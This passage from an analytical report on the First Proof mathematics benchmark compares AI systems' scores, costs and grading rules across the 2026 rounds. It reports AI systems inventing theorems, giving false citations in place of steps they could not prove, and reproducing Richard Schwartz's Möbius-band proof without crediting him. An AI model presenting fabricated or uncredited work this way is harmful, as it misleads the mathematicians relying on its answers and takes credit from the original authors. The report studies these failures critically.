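| Failed | 3 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| All answers | 11 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

A false citation can be more serious than a missing one because it often takes the place of a step that the system could not prove, while a proof that doesn't credit its source is still a proof. On Problem 3, for example, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each attributed two essential lemmas to papers that do not seem to contain them.

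A dash is weak evidence of good citation practice. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 has no mark, although it rests on an invented theorem. Momus has the fewest marks and gave the worst answers. It has none on Problems 1 and 8, where it tried to prove the wrong conclusion, which gave referees little reason to check its references. The dash for the UCLA harness's answer to Problem 8 is stronger evidence, because the referees reported finding no serious citation issues. Even some passing answers without a mark had citation problems. For example, the UCLA harness's answer to Problem 7 cites a textbook by Allen Hatcher in a way that implies he discovered a standard theorem. The true number of answers with faulty citations is therefore probably higher than 23.

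The marks also cover both minor and serious faults. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 has a mark, apparently because it did not cite Khoa Lê's paper where it used his sewing lemma, but all three referees still rated the answer essentially flawless. On Problem 9, ProofCouncil listed the right references but never cited them in the text, and it described results from recent papers as "standard". ChatGPT's answer to the same problem clearly used work by John Lentfer, who co-wrote the problem, without citing it. On Problem 3, Momus reproduced the argument of Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz about boxes without mentioning them.

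### Problem 2: Schwartz's proof without his name

The most serious case is Problem 2, where three systems passed by adapting Richard Schwartz's proof about paper Möbius bands. In *The Optimal Paper Moebius Band*, Schwartz calls the straight segments that cross the band "bends". He labels the two perpendicular bends that form the "T-pattern" *T* and *B*, and the longer and shorter parallel sides of the cut-open band *D* and *H*.

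ProofCouncil followed this paper line by line in places, using both terms and all four letters, but did not cite it. The UCLA harness reproduced the argument in what the editors called "lightly disguised form", with the same four letters. Its bibliography includes two much older papers, by Sadowsky and Wunderlich, but not Schwartz's. Schwartz's introduction presents those two papers as the early work on the subject, so the UCLA harness may have taken both references from there.

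ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz, but only as background for the second half of its answer, which constructs bands close to the limit. It did not acknowledge that the first half, the proof of the lower bound, closely follows his. The table has no mark for this omission. ChatGPT's "incorrect" mark on Problem 2 is for crediting Sadowsky with a smooth surface that Halpern and Weaver were the first to construct. Only Momus cited Schwartz for the lower bound, in an answer that failed.

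The question doesn't mention Möbius bands, bends or T-patterns, so the vocabulary was borrowed from elsewhere. The terms don't identify the source, since Schwartz had already used them in *On The Optimal Paper Moebius Band* and in a second paper from the same month. But √3 was still a conjecture in both papers. Schwartz's 2020 attempt to get close to it also contained what he later called "an idiotic mistake": he thought cutting the band open gives a parallelogram, when it gives a trapezoid. A correct argument that ends at √3 must therefore go back to the later paper, or to something based on it, such as the informal notes Schwartz wrote for students.

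The four letters are stronger evidence than the similar reasoning. Anyone describing a T-shape might choose *T*, but *D* and *H* have no obvious meaning. Schwartz used different letters when he outlined the proof of Problem 2, calling the two segments *A* and *B*. A system working from scratch would be very unlikely to pick the same letters for the same four objects.

### Problem 1: the suspected use of Turetsky's work

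On Problem 1, the referees of the UCLA and ChatGPT answers criticised both for not citing a technique published by Dan Turetsky. They also wanted references to two later papers, one by Csima and Rossegger and one by Alvir, Greenberg, Harrison-Trainor and Turetsky. One referee thought it "reasonably likely" that the systems had known of Turetsky's work, a remark the editors quote for both answers. Apart from the similar argument, the referee's main reason was that the problem shares keywords with the title of Turetsky's paper, *Coding in the Automorphism Group of a Computably Categorical Structure*, so a system that searched for the problem's main terms could easily have found it.

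This is much weaker evidence than the letters in Problem 2. The editors do not report any copied phrases or notation, and similar ideas can arise without copying. For example, the referees found ProofCouncil's ideas on the same problem very similar to those of the human proof, which ProofCouncil cannot have copied because it was unpublished. The resemblance between the UCLA and ChatGPT answers is also weak evidence of copying, because both systems run on GPT-5.5 Pro and may have produced the same idea separately.

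In a more suggestive case from February, Gemini and ChatGPT both solved a problem with the same published technique and neither cited it, according to the problem's contributor, writing in Silicon Reckoner. The contributor's own solution did not use that technique. Only the similarity of the two answers raised suspicion. Since the models came from different companies, a common source in the literature was a more natural explanation.

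### Retrieved, recalled or rebuilt

A system can arrive at a published argument by finding the paper during the run, reproducing what it learned in training, or working out the argument independently. For Problem 2, the letters practically rule out that ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness worked it out independently. It is harder to tell whether they found the paper during the run or reproduced the argument from training.

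Retrieval was possible because the systems had access to papers during the test. In the April screen, several models without web access failed to solve Problem 2, which weakly suggests that remembering Schwartz's proof was not enough. But those models were weaker than GPT-5.5 Pro and had only 30 minutes per query.

The report by Abouzaid and colleagues does not establish whether the systems looked up the proof for Problem 2 or recalled it from training. First Proof published the systems' logs, which might settle the matter, but the report does not use them to trace the source of any answer to this problem. The three systems that passed each read at least 100,000 tokens on it, enough for several papers, but the harnesses' counts also include their own drafts and reviews. A log showing that a system opened Schwartz's paper would prove retrieval. If no such step appeared, recall would be more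 likely but still unproven, because a log of the run does not record what the model saw in training, and a search tool may pass on parts of a paper without leaving a full copy in the log.

The token counts are more informative on Problem 6. ChatGPT's input was fewer than 5,000 tokens, including the question and the prompt, which is too few to include most research papers. The referees still flagged a missing citation. The input probably did not include the uncited work, so ChatGPT either learned the material in training or had no information about the work.

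### Was it plagiarism?

Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such an answer to Problem 2 "would have been flagged for plagiarism", and the editors thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's version immediately. Williams was a little more cautious in Scientific American: "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism." None of them directly accused an AI system of plagiarism.

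This caution is reasonable, because the word describes both a text and somebody's conduct. A journal can judge the text by comparing it with Schwartz's paper, and the answers from ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness clearly fail that comparison. Judging conduct means establishing whether the author knew the source and hid it. An editor can ask a human author, who may have an innocent explanation or may add the reference. A model's explanation of its own answer would be much weaker evidence, because the model may not be able to distinguish an argument it remembered from one it derived.

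The First Proof systems were writing for mathematicians, so their answers needed citations even if a test answer makes no claim to originality. Students can reproduce known proofs in exams without footnotes, but ChatGPT's prompt asked for the "rigor and scholarship prevailing in mathematical literature", and the referees had instructions to assess attribution.

A mathematician who puts such a proof into a paper is responsible for it, but may not know that the argument is somebody else's. Schwartz, who worked on the original problem on and off for about four years, would lose the credit either way. Williams hopes that mathematicians can press the AI companies to make their products follow scientific ethics.

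### Why the prompts and checks did not help

Moskowitz reports that all the systems had been prompted to cite fully, but the published prompts are less demanding than this suggests. ChatGPT was asked for "either complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement. A model can meet that request by writing out a borrowed proof in full without citing its source, because the prompt treats a citation as a substitute for a proof and not as credit for an idea. Only the general reference to scholarship at the end of the prompt covers giving credit.

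ProofCouncil's critic has a similar weakness. Under the instructions that Schmitt and colleagues published, it must find any issue that could affect the "mathematical validity" of the answer. Leaving out Schwartz's name does not affect validity, and checking the citations in an answer will not reveal a missing one. The instructions require the critic to reject an answer with the wrong margins or font size, but not one that uses somebody else's argument without credit.

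False citations should have been easier to catch, since the critic had to look them up. It still accepted ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, which supported its central claim with false citations. *QED* (2026), which describes another system for proving theorems, reports that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models, including GPT-5.5, had errors of this sort when no separate program checked them. Its developers concluded that such a checker was essential. A checker would not help with missing citations, however.

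Finding a missing citation requires a different search, for published work that resembles the finished answer. This would have been easy on Problem 2, because a search for ProofCouncil's own terms could have led to Schwartz, one of whose earlier papers is called *Paper Moebius Bands with T Patterns*.

### What the citations would have cost

These answers passed because the editors had ruled that poor citations could not bring a correct and comprehensible answer below minor revisions. Two stricter rules show how much depended on that decision:

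| Rule | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | Solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Fail the four worst cases | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Fail every flagged answer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the four worst cases, the editors called a passing answer's citations egregious or unacceptable, or thought they would lead to immediate rejection. These were the answers to Problem 2 from ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness, and the answers to Problem 1 from the UCLA harness and ChatGPT. The last rule is too harsh, since it would fail ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5 over a minor omission. The middle rule is closer to what a journal might do. It would break the official tie between the UCLA harness and ChatGPT and leave the total of seven solved problems unchanged.

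### Separate scores in October

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that attribution had a separate score in the October round. The referees judged the citations adequate in 4 of the 10 answers from OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and in 7 of 10 from ProofCouncil, which by then used Astra as a base model.

First Proof concluded that the leading models cite the literature substantially better than before. The figures also suggest an improvement, since in June the referees flagged nothing in only two of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers and three of ProofCouncil's nine. But the figures are not directly comparable, because "adequate" may allow small faults that the referees would have flagged in June, and the problems were different. It is also unclear whether any of those problems was closely related to one in the literature, as Problem 2 was.

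ProofCouncil's lead over its base model suggests that a harness can improve citations, but the sample is small. Even if ProofCouncil did better on three problems and worse on none, two equally good systems would produce a split that lopsided a quarter of the time.

The number of correct answers in October still includes answers with inadequate citations. At least two of ProofCouncil's nine correct answers and at least three of GPT-6 Astra's seven did not cite their sources adequately.

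## Comparison with the first batch of February 2026

First Proof's February and June scores are not directly comparable because the two rounds had very different rules. In February, anyone could enter with any model and as much help as they liked, and nobody officially graded the answers.

### The February rules

The founders posted ten problems on 5 February 2026, along with encrypted copies of their own proofs, and published the proofs at the end of 13 February. Entrants had a little over eight days, described in most accounts as a week.

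According to the project's website, a solution counted only if the AI worked autonomously and did "not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content". The organisers did not enforce this rule, which was open to interpretation. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) wondered whether a person could ask a model to clarify a step, and whether experts could pick the best of several attempts. They read the rules as allowing experts to pick, although this could give an entrant a huge advantage.

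The founders also screened the February problems differently. Over a few weeks, they tried about 20 candidates on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro to see whether the models understood the question and whether they turned up an existing answer. Unlike in June, a problem could stay in the set if a model solved it, because Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to find the boundary between what the models could and could not do.

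### Two out of ten for public models

On 4 and 5 February the founders ran the problems on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. They used two prompts, one with an instruction not to search the web. Each problem's author then commented on the best answer. Tamara Kolda, who wrote Problem 10, names "Gemini Deep Research", a different Google product, in her post for Silicon Reckoner, but the project's own papers both say Deep Think.

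The authors accepted two answers. Joe Kileel called the best answer to Problem 9 essentially correct, though its proof differed from his. The problem extends a theorem he published in 2024 from the third-order case to the fourth, so a model that found that paper would have had an advantage. Problem 10 asks for a fast way to solve a large system of equations. The best answer used a published technique without crediting it and needed less computation than Kolda's own solution.

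The failures varied widely. Problem 3 asked for a random process that settles into a given probability distribution. The models proposed the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which can produce any distribution whose formula it is given, but the question had ruled this out. On Problem 1, ChatGPT quoted a rough sketch from Martin Hairer's website and claimed it was a detailed proof. On Problem 5, Andrew Blumberg found the main statement essentially correct but some details of the proof "sketched or slightly garbled". The June referees might have passed that answer, so the public models' score could be three by their standard.

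### OpenAI's internal model

OpenAI published answers to all ten problems as the deadline passed. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct (Howlett 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Within a week the company had withdrawn one of the six. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, OpenAI lists its answers to Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 as probably correct and accepts that its answer to Problem 2 was wrong.

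The company described its supervision as "limited". Researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising in an earlier attempt. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed drafts back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

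The model was also still in training. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it could at first solve only Problems 9 and 10, the same two the public models solved. It solved Problem 6 later and Problem 4 two days after that. The score of five therefore combines results from successive versions of the model, and no single version is known to have solved all five.

It is probably impossible to establish now exactly how much the hints from OpenAI's researchers helped. The trade publication The Stack reports that the researchers did not keep clear transcripts, and the prompts that OpenAI later added to its paper only "aim to simulate" what they had typed. Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, reported in a research roundup that one prompt for Problem 6 recommended a "BSS barrier" type of argument, a technique named after three mathematicians, one of whom, Daniel Spielman, wrote the problem.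 If the model had already tried the technique itself, as OpenAI's general description suggests, the researchers contributed only the judgement that it was worth pursuing. That is still a substantial contribution, since choosing the right approach can be most of the work on a lemma.

Silicon Reckoner's editor called this human input "strictly against the rules", and it does conflict with the website's definition of a solution. But the organisers were running an informal experiment, and OpenAI itself disclosed the help and asked for a more rigorous test next time. Pachocki admitted that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired". The five answers are best read as showing what OpenAI's researchers and their model could do together in a week.

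### Google DeepMind's Aletheia

Google DeepMind's team was stricter about autonomy. It pasted the problems into Aletheia without changes, used a fixed prompt to check and format the output, and did not interact with the model again. It e-mailed the answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline.

The team ran two versions, which differed in their base model. Both returned answers to the same six problems and nothing on the other four. Feng and colleagues then asked mathematicians, some of them partly affiliated with Google, whether each answer was publishable after minor revisions. This is nearly the same standard as a passing grade in June, but here the entrant chose the judges. For each problem, the better of the two answers received these verdicts:

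| Problem | Experts who judged it correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 |
| 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | 4 of 4 |
| 10 | 2 of 2 |

The score of six depends on counting both attempts. Version A was right on four problems, and Version B was right on five, or four without the disputed Problem 8. Version B misread Problem 5 by using an outdated definition.

Version A's proof for Problem 7 looked right but failed because it applied a rule for finite spaces to an infinite one. The problem asks whether a certain kind of group can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has the same rational homology as a point. Such a cover has Euler characteristic 1. The group contains an element of order 2, which pairs up the points of the cover. The argument was that gluing the pairs together halves the Euler characteristic, so 1 would have to be even and no such manifold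 could exist. Shmuel Weinberger, who wrote the problem, gives an infinite example in which the space and its glued version both have Euler characteristic 1. Some of the public models' answers contained the same mistake.

Version B found a valid proof, at a computing cost about ten times higher than the team had seen on any earlier problem. Weinberger had listed the question as open in a 2023 book. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which used the two answers to test an automatic proof checker, also treats version A's answer as invalid and version B's as valid. It notes that the problem leaves unstated the assumption that the groups are linear. Specialists conventionally make this assumption, but its omission could lead a checker to report a false error.

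The seven experts on Problem 8 largely agreed about the mathematics. The problem asks whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces. None found an error in version B's answer, but two thought it gave too little detail at the step where the smoothed corners must join the edges. Mohammed Abouzaid, who wrote the problem, had found errors at the same step in the public models' answers and thought fixing them would take "significant computations". Under June's test for repairs, version B's answer might well have received a failing grade of major revisions.

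The expert opinions were not very stable, either. Before the deadline, all three experts had approved version A's answer to Problem 8 after a quick look, but the team later downgraded it to inadequate. The team had also guessed that version B's proof of Problem 7 was wrong.

### Which problems anyone solved

| Problem | Field | Public models, founders' tests | OpenAI | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
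| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Wrong | Not claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 2 | Representation theory | Wrong | Withdrawn | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Wrong | Not claimed | No answer | No answer |
| 4 | Polynomials with real roots | Wrong | Probably correct | No answer | No answer |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Nearly correct | Probably correct | Correct | Misread |
| 6 | Spectral graph theory | Unsolved | Probably correct | No answer | No answer |
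| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Wrong | Not claimed | Wrong | Correct |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Gaps | Not claimed | Inadequate | Disputed |
| 9 | Tensor analysis | Correct | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Probably correct | Correct | Correct |

Together, the two companies' answers cover every problem except 1 and 3, which gives the eight that Scientific American reported as at least partly solved. Moskowitz says "at least six", and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) says "over half". These figures are compatible, and they differ because the total depends on which solutions are counted. Excluding the disputed Problem 8 leaves seven, and also excluding Problems 4 and 6, which only OpenAI's supervised model solved, leaves five.

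### The two rounds side by side

| | February | June |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proof | About 5 pages at most | 8 pages at most |
| Problems that screening models had solved | Allowed | None |
| Time for the AI systems | Just over 8 days | 24 hours |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof |
| Human help | Against the guidelines, but nobody checked | None after the start |
| Unreleased models | Allowed | Excluded |
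| Attempts | Any number, and entrants could choose the best | One answer per problem |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three referees per answer, who did not know which system wrote it |

### Two out of ten against five out of ten

The most comparable results from the two rounds are those of public models without an added harness. The founders' tests in February produced two correct answers, and about four months later ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave passing answers to five problems.

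Several of the differences make the improvement look smaller than it was. The February score combines two models and two prompts, so it is the best of several answers to each problem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had one answer per problem, with a retry on Problem 6. More importantly, the June set contained no problem that the screening models had solved, while the February set contained two that public models could already do. Suppose that the models used for screening in April could solve a fifth of ordinary lemmas, the same share as the public models in February. Putting those lemmas back would raise ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's rate from 50% to

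0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

Other differences may exaggerate the improvement. An OpenAI researcher wrote the June prompt, whereas the founders wrote their own in February. Authors judged the February answers to their own problems. At least one February answer that narrowly failed might have passed under June's lenient rule about presentation. Nobody knows whether the June problems were easier in some way that the screening did not remove.

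The difference could also be due to chance. If the two sets were equally hard and the models equally good, seven successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as five and two about 35% of the time.

A cleaner comparison would have been to run ChatGPT 5.2 Pro alongside ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the June problems before their release, with the same referees judging both. The reverse test, giving new models the February problems, would not be fair because the solutions are online. At June's prices the extra run would probably have cost little, although the referees would have had ten more answers to read.

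### "At least six" against seven

The combined totals are a much worse comparison. February's total includes results from two large companies' unreleased models, and it allows human hints and any number of attempts. June's total of seven comes from four systems that used only public models and ran once. Comparing it with the higher February count of eight would make AI appear to have got worse.

A more useful comparison leaves out the companies' internal systems, which reduces the February total to three problems, the founders' two and one more that outside groups solved with their own harnesses. On this count, public models went from three to seven, or to six without ProofCouncil's partial answer to Problem 3. The rules favoured the February groups, which had more time, could choose among their answers and could use undisclosed human help. But the June harnesses came from well-organised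 university teams with budgets of thousands of dollars, which may explain some of the gain. Two equally good sets of systems would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to three about 18% of the time.

Aletheia and ProofCouncil each solved six problems, and both teams aimed at roughly the same standard of correctness. Aletheia needed the better of two attempts, while ProofCouncil needed only one. This suggests that by June a university team could get about as much out of public models as Google had got out of an internal system in February. The problems and judges were different, so the comparison shows only roughly how far behind the public tools were.

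A smaller share of Aletheia's answers failed, which the scores do not show. The experts accepted nine of its 12 answers, including the disputed one, while 22 of the 39 answers in June failed. Feng and colleagues designed Aletheia to give no answer when it had no solution, because they think many mathematicians would accept fewer solved problems in exchange for answers they can trust. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the February models had solved perhaps eight problems but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

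### What improved

The results make it likely that publicly available AI became clearly better at proving research lemmas between February and June. All the reasonable comparisons of public models show an improvement, and June's stricter screen makes chance a less convincing explanation than the percentages above suggest. The size of the improvement is very uncertain.

There is much less sign that the answers became more honest. In February, Blumberg saw models cite nonexistent lemmas and, in one case, a nonexistent paper. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem for Problem 4. Kolda's February complaint about an uncredited technique could also be made about the June answers.

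The older model did better in one respect. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro admitted that it could not solve Spielman's problem, which is to find a number that works for every network, and it proved that the number could be at most 1/2. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro apparently made no such admission in June, but the prompts may explain the difference, since the models were asked only for "a best effort" in February and were told to give a complete proof in June.

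## What later systems scored, up to the third batch of October 2026

Since June, other systems have reported higher scores than ProofCouncil's six, on both the June problems and new ones. The scores on new problems are much better evidence, because specialists graded the answers and the systems produced them before the solutions were public.

### Later attempts on the June problems

The highest reported score on the June set comes from Ansatz, a harness built mainly at UCLA. In September, its developers counted ten passes, consisting of nine complete proofs and a partial answer to Problem 3. In Ansatz, several copies of a model work in parallel and submit intermediate claims to a separate verifier, which starts each review afresh. The harness stores every accepted claim with links to the claims it relies on. Another model, the curator, rates how promising the unfinished approaches look.

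*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, the paper on Ansatz, also gives totals for three other systems. A setup called Plain passed four problems, OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed six and the harness Danus passed seven. Danus already stored accepted claims in a graph of this kind (*Danus*, 2026). Codex and Danus both passed Problem 5, which only ProofCouncil had solved in June. The AI companies do not seem to have published their own reruns.

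No expert graded Ansatz's proofs. Its verifier ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that wrote them. In June, ProofCouncil's critic apparently accepted six answers, and the referees rejected one of those. If Ansatz's verifier is about as reliable, referees would reject one or two of Ansatz's nine proofs.

The developers also tested the system without a separate verifier. The models that proposed claims reviewed their own work and rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, and the developers had to withdraw a claimed solution to Problem 5. The 206 claims were not a random sample, so the true error rate may differ from 10%. The result supports using a separate verifier, but it doesn't show that one catches every error.

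Ansatz also had more time on the hardest problems. Eight of its nine proofs came from a first pass that took about 14 hours in total, within June's 24-hour limit. The ninth, for Problem 4, needed a second run. Ansatz spent about 29 hours over two runs on Problem 3 and produced 4,102 accepted claims, but no complete answer.

Even with expert grading, a score obtained after 10 June would count for less, because the solutions and referee reports are online. Blocking web access, as Ansatz's developers did, can't remove anything a model learned in training. Developers can also read the reports and adjust their software to avoid the mistakes described there, perhaps without meaning to tailor it to the test. A team that reruns a public test can also see its score before deciding whether to publish it. Tao and Sahai, who helped lead UCLA's June entry, are among the Ansatz paper's authors, so the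 team knew the test well.

### The public experiment

First Proof also planned an informal public round on a separate set of problems, including Gilbert's. In June, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences described it as a "community experiment" due in a few weeks, and First Proof now lists it among its past rounds. It seems to have had little influence on how the project measures progress, since the October press release compares the new scores only with those of the formal June test. If entrants ran their own systems, as in February's public round, its results would have the same weaknesses.

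### The third batch

The next formal test took place in October. The limit on the length of the human proofs rose from eight pages to 12, and every proposed problem went through a first round of refereeing before the editors chose ten. First Proof ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again giving each 24 hours and no human input. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October, and the results came out on 14 October.

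| System | Built by | Base models | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | The IMProofBench team | Two versions of GPT-6 Astra, plus two Claude models (Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5) and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No others; one query per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | An academic team | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | A team led by Zhengyang Zhang | Kimi K3 | 0 |

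Referees gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, each on a scale from −1 to 1. An answer counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5, so it could still contain small errors that were easy to fix. Blank answers scored zero for correctness, as did partial results that the system acknowledged as partial.

Every problem received at least one correct answer. ProofCouncil solved two problems that no other system did, "flow entropy" and "Tyurin mirrors", and a third on which GPT-6 Astra failed. But it failed on "geodesic boundaries", where GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 with a single query. The two systems therefore differed on four problems, and ProofCouncil did better on three. Two equally good systems would split four problems at least that unevenly 63% of the time.

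Ansatz also attempted the October problems after they were published, and its own verifier accepted proofs of the same nine that ProofCouncil had solved. It worked on "geodesic boundaries" for about nine hours and used 83 million tokens without finding a proof. Ansatz was running on GPT-6 Astra, which had passed with one query, but the model could search the web during that query and Ansatz could not.

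The MerLean harness could call GPT-6 Astra without limit, but it solved three fewer problems than the same model did with one query per problem. The cause may be its design or how much work it gave to its other model, GPT-6.1 Sol. In June, the UCLA harness only matched its base model, so ProofCouncil is the only harness in the two tests shown to have beaten a single query to its main model.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, one whose weights are published for anyone to download and run. All its answers contained major errors, and the run cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil's. The referees thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof contrasts this with a May estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models on general tests. A single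 harness is weak evidence about open-weight models in general, and First Proof will test such systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

The separate scores also show that writing has not improved as much as correctness. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on only four answers, and about a third of its answers had a negative average. Attribution improved but still had gaps.

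### What the penalty changes

In June, a wrong answer carried no penalty, even though referees had to work through up to 12 pages to find the mistake. First Proof later introduced negative scores so that systems would give no answer rather than a wrong one.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and that a system's answer has a probability *p* of being correct. Its expected score is

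$$p - (1-p) = 2p-1,$$

while a blank scores zero. The system should submit only if *p* is above 1/2. With a milder penalty of −0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3.

Take a system with a 90% chance on each of six problems and a 20% chance on each of the other four:

| Strategy | Expected correct answers | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Submit all ten | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Submit only the six likely ones | 5.4 | 4.8 |

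Holding back the four weak answers doubles the score but lowers the number of problems solved. A system has to identify its weak answers to do this, so the penalty rewards good self-assessment as well as good mathematics. It also rewards disclosing gaps, because labeling an unconvincing proof as partial avoids the penalty, scores zero, and can still give the reader something useful.

Siege declined five of the ten problems, and it appears to be the only system that declined any. Of the five answers it did submit, three were correct. MerLean solved four problems but apparently submitted answers to all ten. A crude calculation, with 1 for every correct answer and −1 for every other submission, changes their order:

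| System | Correct | Submitted, not correct | Declined | Crude total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The referees' scores were averages that could fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so the real totals will differ. By the same crude method, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with five passes and five failures in June, would have scored zero, the same as a system that submitted nothing.

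The published headline still counts correct answers, so a wild guess can only help a system's result, and Siege's caution makes it look weaker. A developer who cares about the headline has no reason to decline any problem. The penalty will probably change behaviour only if First Proof ranks systems by their total score.

### How much progress "two more problems" shows

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. OpenAI's model went from five to seven. ProofCouncil scored six in June, or seven with credit for the missing answer to Problem 6. Under October's rules it might have scored only five, because its answer to Problem 3 was partial and an acknowledged partial result now scores zero. ProofCouncil's gain is therefore between two and four problems, without adjusting for differences between the tests.

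Those differences are large. The October problems were new, and nobody has measured whether they were harder. The longer page limit suggests they may have been. If so, the gain understates the progress. A First Proof score also depends on which models had already failed on the candidate problems, as the June test showed, so seven out of ten may not mean the same thing in both rounds.

The grading also changed. In June, the editors read the referees' reports and decided whether an answer passed, whereas in October the result depended on the referees' average score. If one referee gives an answer 1 and another gives it −0.2, the average is 0.4 and the answer fails, even though an editor might have sided with the first referee.

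*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches into a single success rate for these reasons. Comparing them has much the same problem, and the samples would be too small to show much even if the two sets had been equally hard and graded identically. If ability had not changed, a split at least as uneven as seven and nine would occur 58% of the time, and one at least as uneven as six and nine 30% of the time.

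The cause of the improvement is also unclear. ProofCouncil replaced nearly all its base models between June and October. It ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro in June, as Schmitt and colleagues describe, and could use GPT-6 Astra in October. By First Proof's count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model gained the same number of problems, so the newer model is the most likely explanation for most of ProofCouncil's gain. First Proof could have checked this by also running the June version of ProofCouncil, or just ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, on the October problems. Running just ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have cost roughly $100 and taken some of the referees' time.

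The fall in cost is easier to establish, though not to explain:

| | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, total | $3,186 | $1,888 |
| ProofCouncil, per solved problem | $531 | $210 |
| OpenAI's model, total | $117 | $36 |
| OpenAI's model, per solved problem | $23 | $5 |

The price of a single query to OpenAI's model fell faster than that of the ProofCouncil harness, which cost 27 times as much in June and 52 times as much in October. ProofCouncil's two additional solutions in October cost $926 each, compared with $1,540 in June.

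Even so, the improvement is fairly clear. Public models without an added harness solved more problems in each round, while the permitted length of the proofs rose each time. But "two more problems" is a poor estimate of the rate of improvement.

### AI mathematics since June

The June test scored the public models of spring 2026, and AI has since solved problems far harder than a First Proof lemma. In September, OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize problems, by constructing a smoothly forced fluid flow whose velocity becomes unbounded in finite time. According to *From Solvers to Research*, about 10,000 AI agents wrote some 130 billion tokens over 88 hours, more than 6,000 times what the UCLA harness wrote in the whole June test. On 6 October, the day after First Proof finished running its five systems, OpenAI released results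 on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI described 63% of them as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought this result "was complete science fiction". Other papers, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), prove the Unique Games Conjecture and show that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour.

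These results do not give a success rate comparable to ProofCouncil's six out of ten, because OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, then selected and grouped the results, and some of its 372 entries contain several theorems. It also used an unreleased model, which First Proof would not have allowed. But the average result took only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, so most needed far less effort than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a shared sign error, a kind of mistake that First Proof still needs referees to catch.

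## How the press reported the result

In the week or so after 10 June, news stories about the same 39 graded answers variously reported that humans had beaten AI, that AI had earned a "C–", and that AI might be about to end mathematics as a human activity.

### The headlines and the articles under them

On 12 June, *Nature* published an article by Castelvecchi headlined "Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test". Castelvecchi repeats the claim in the first paragraph, writing that the models "didn't live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". But neither the article nor the official report by Abouzaid and colleagues gives a score for any human, and the report never compares the systems' success rate with that of people.

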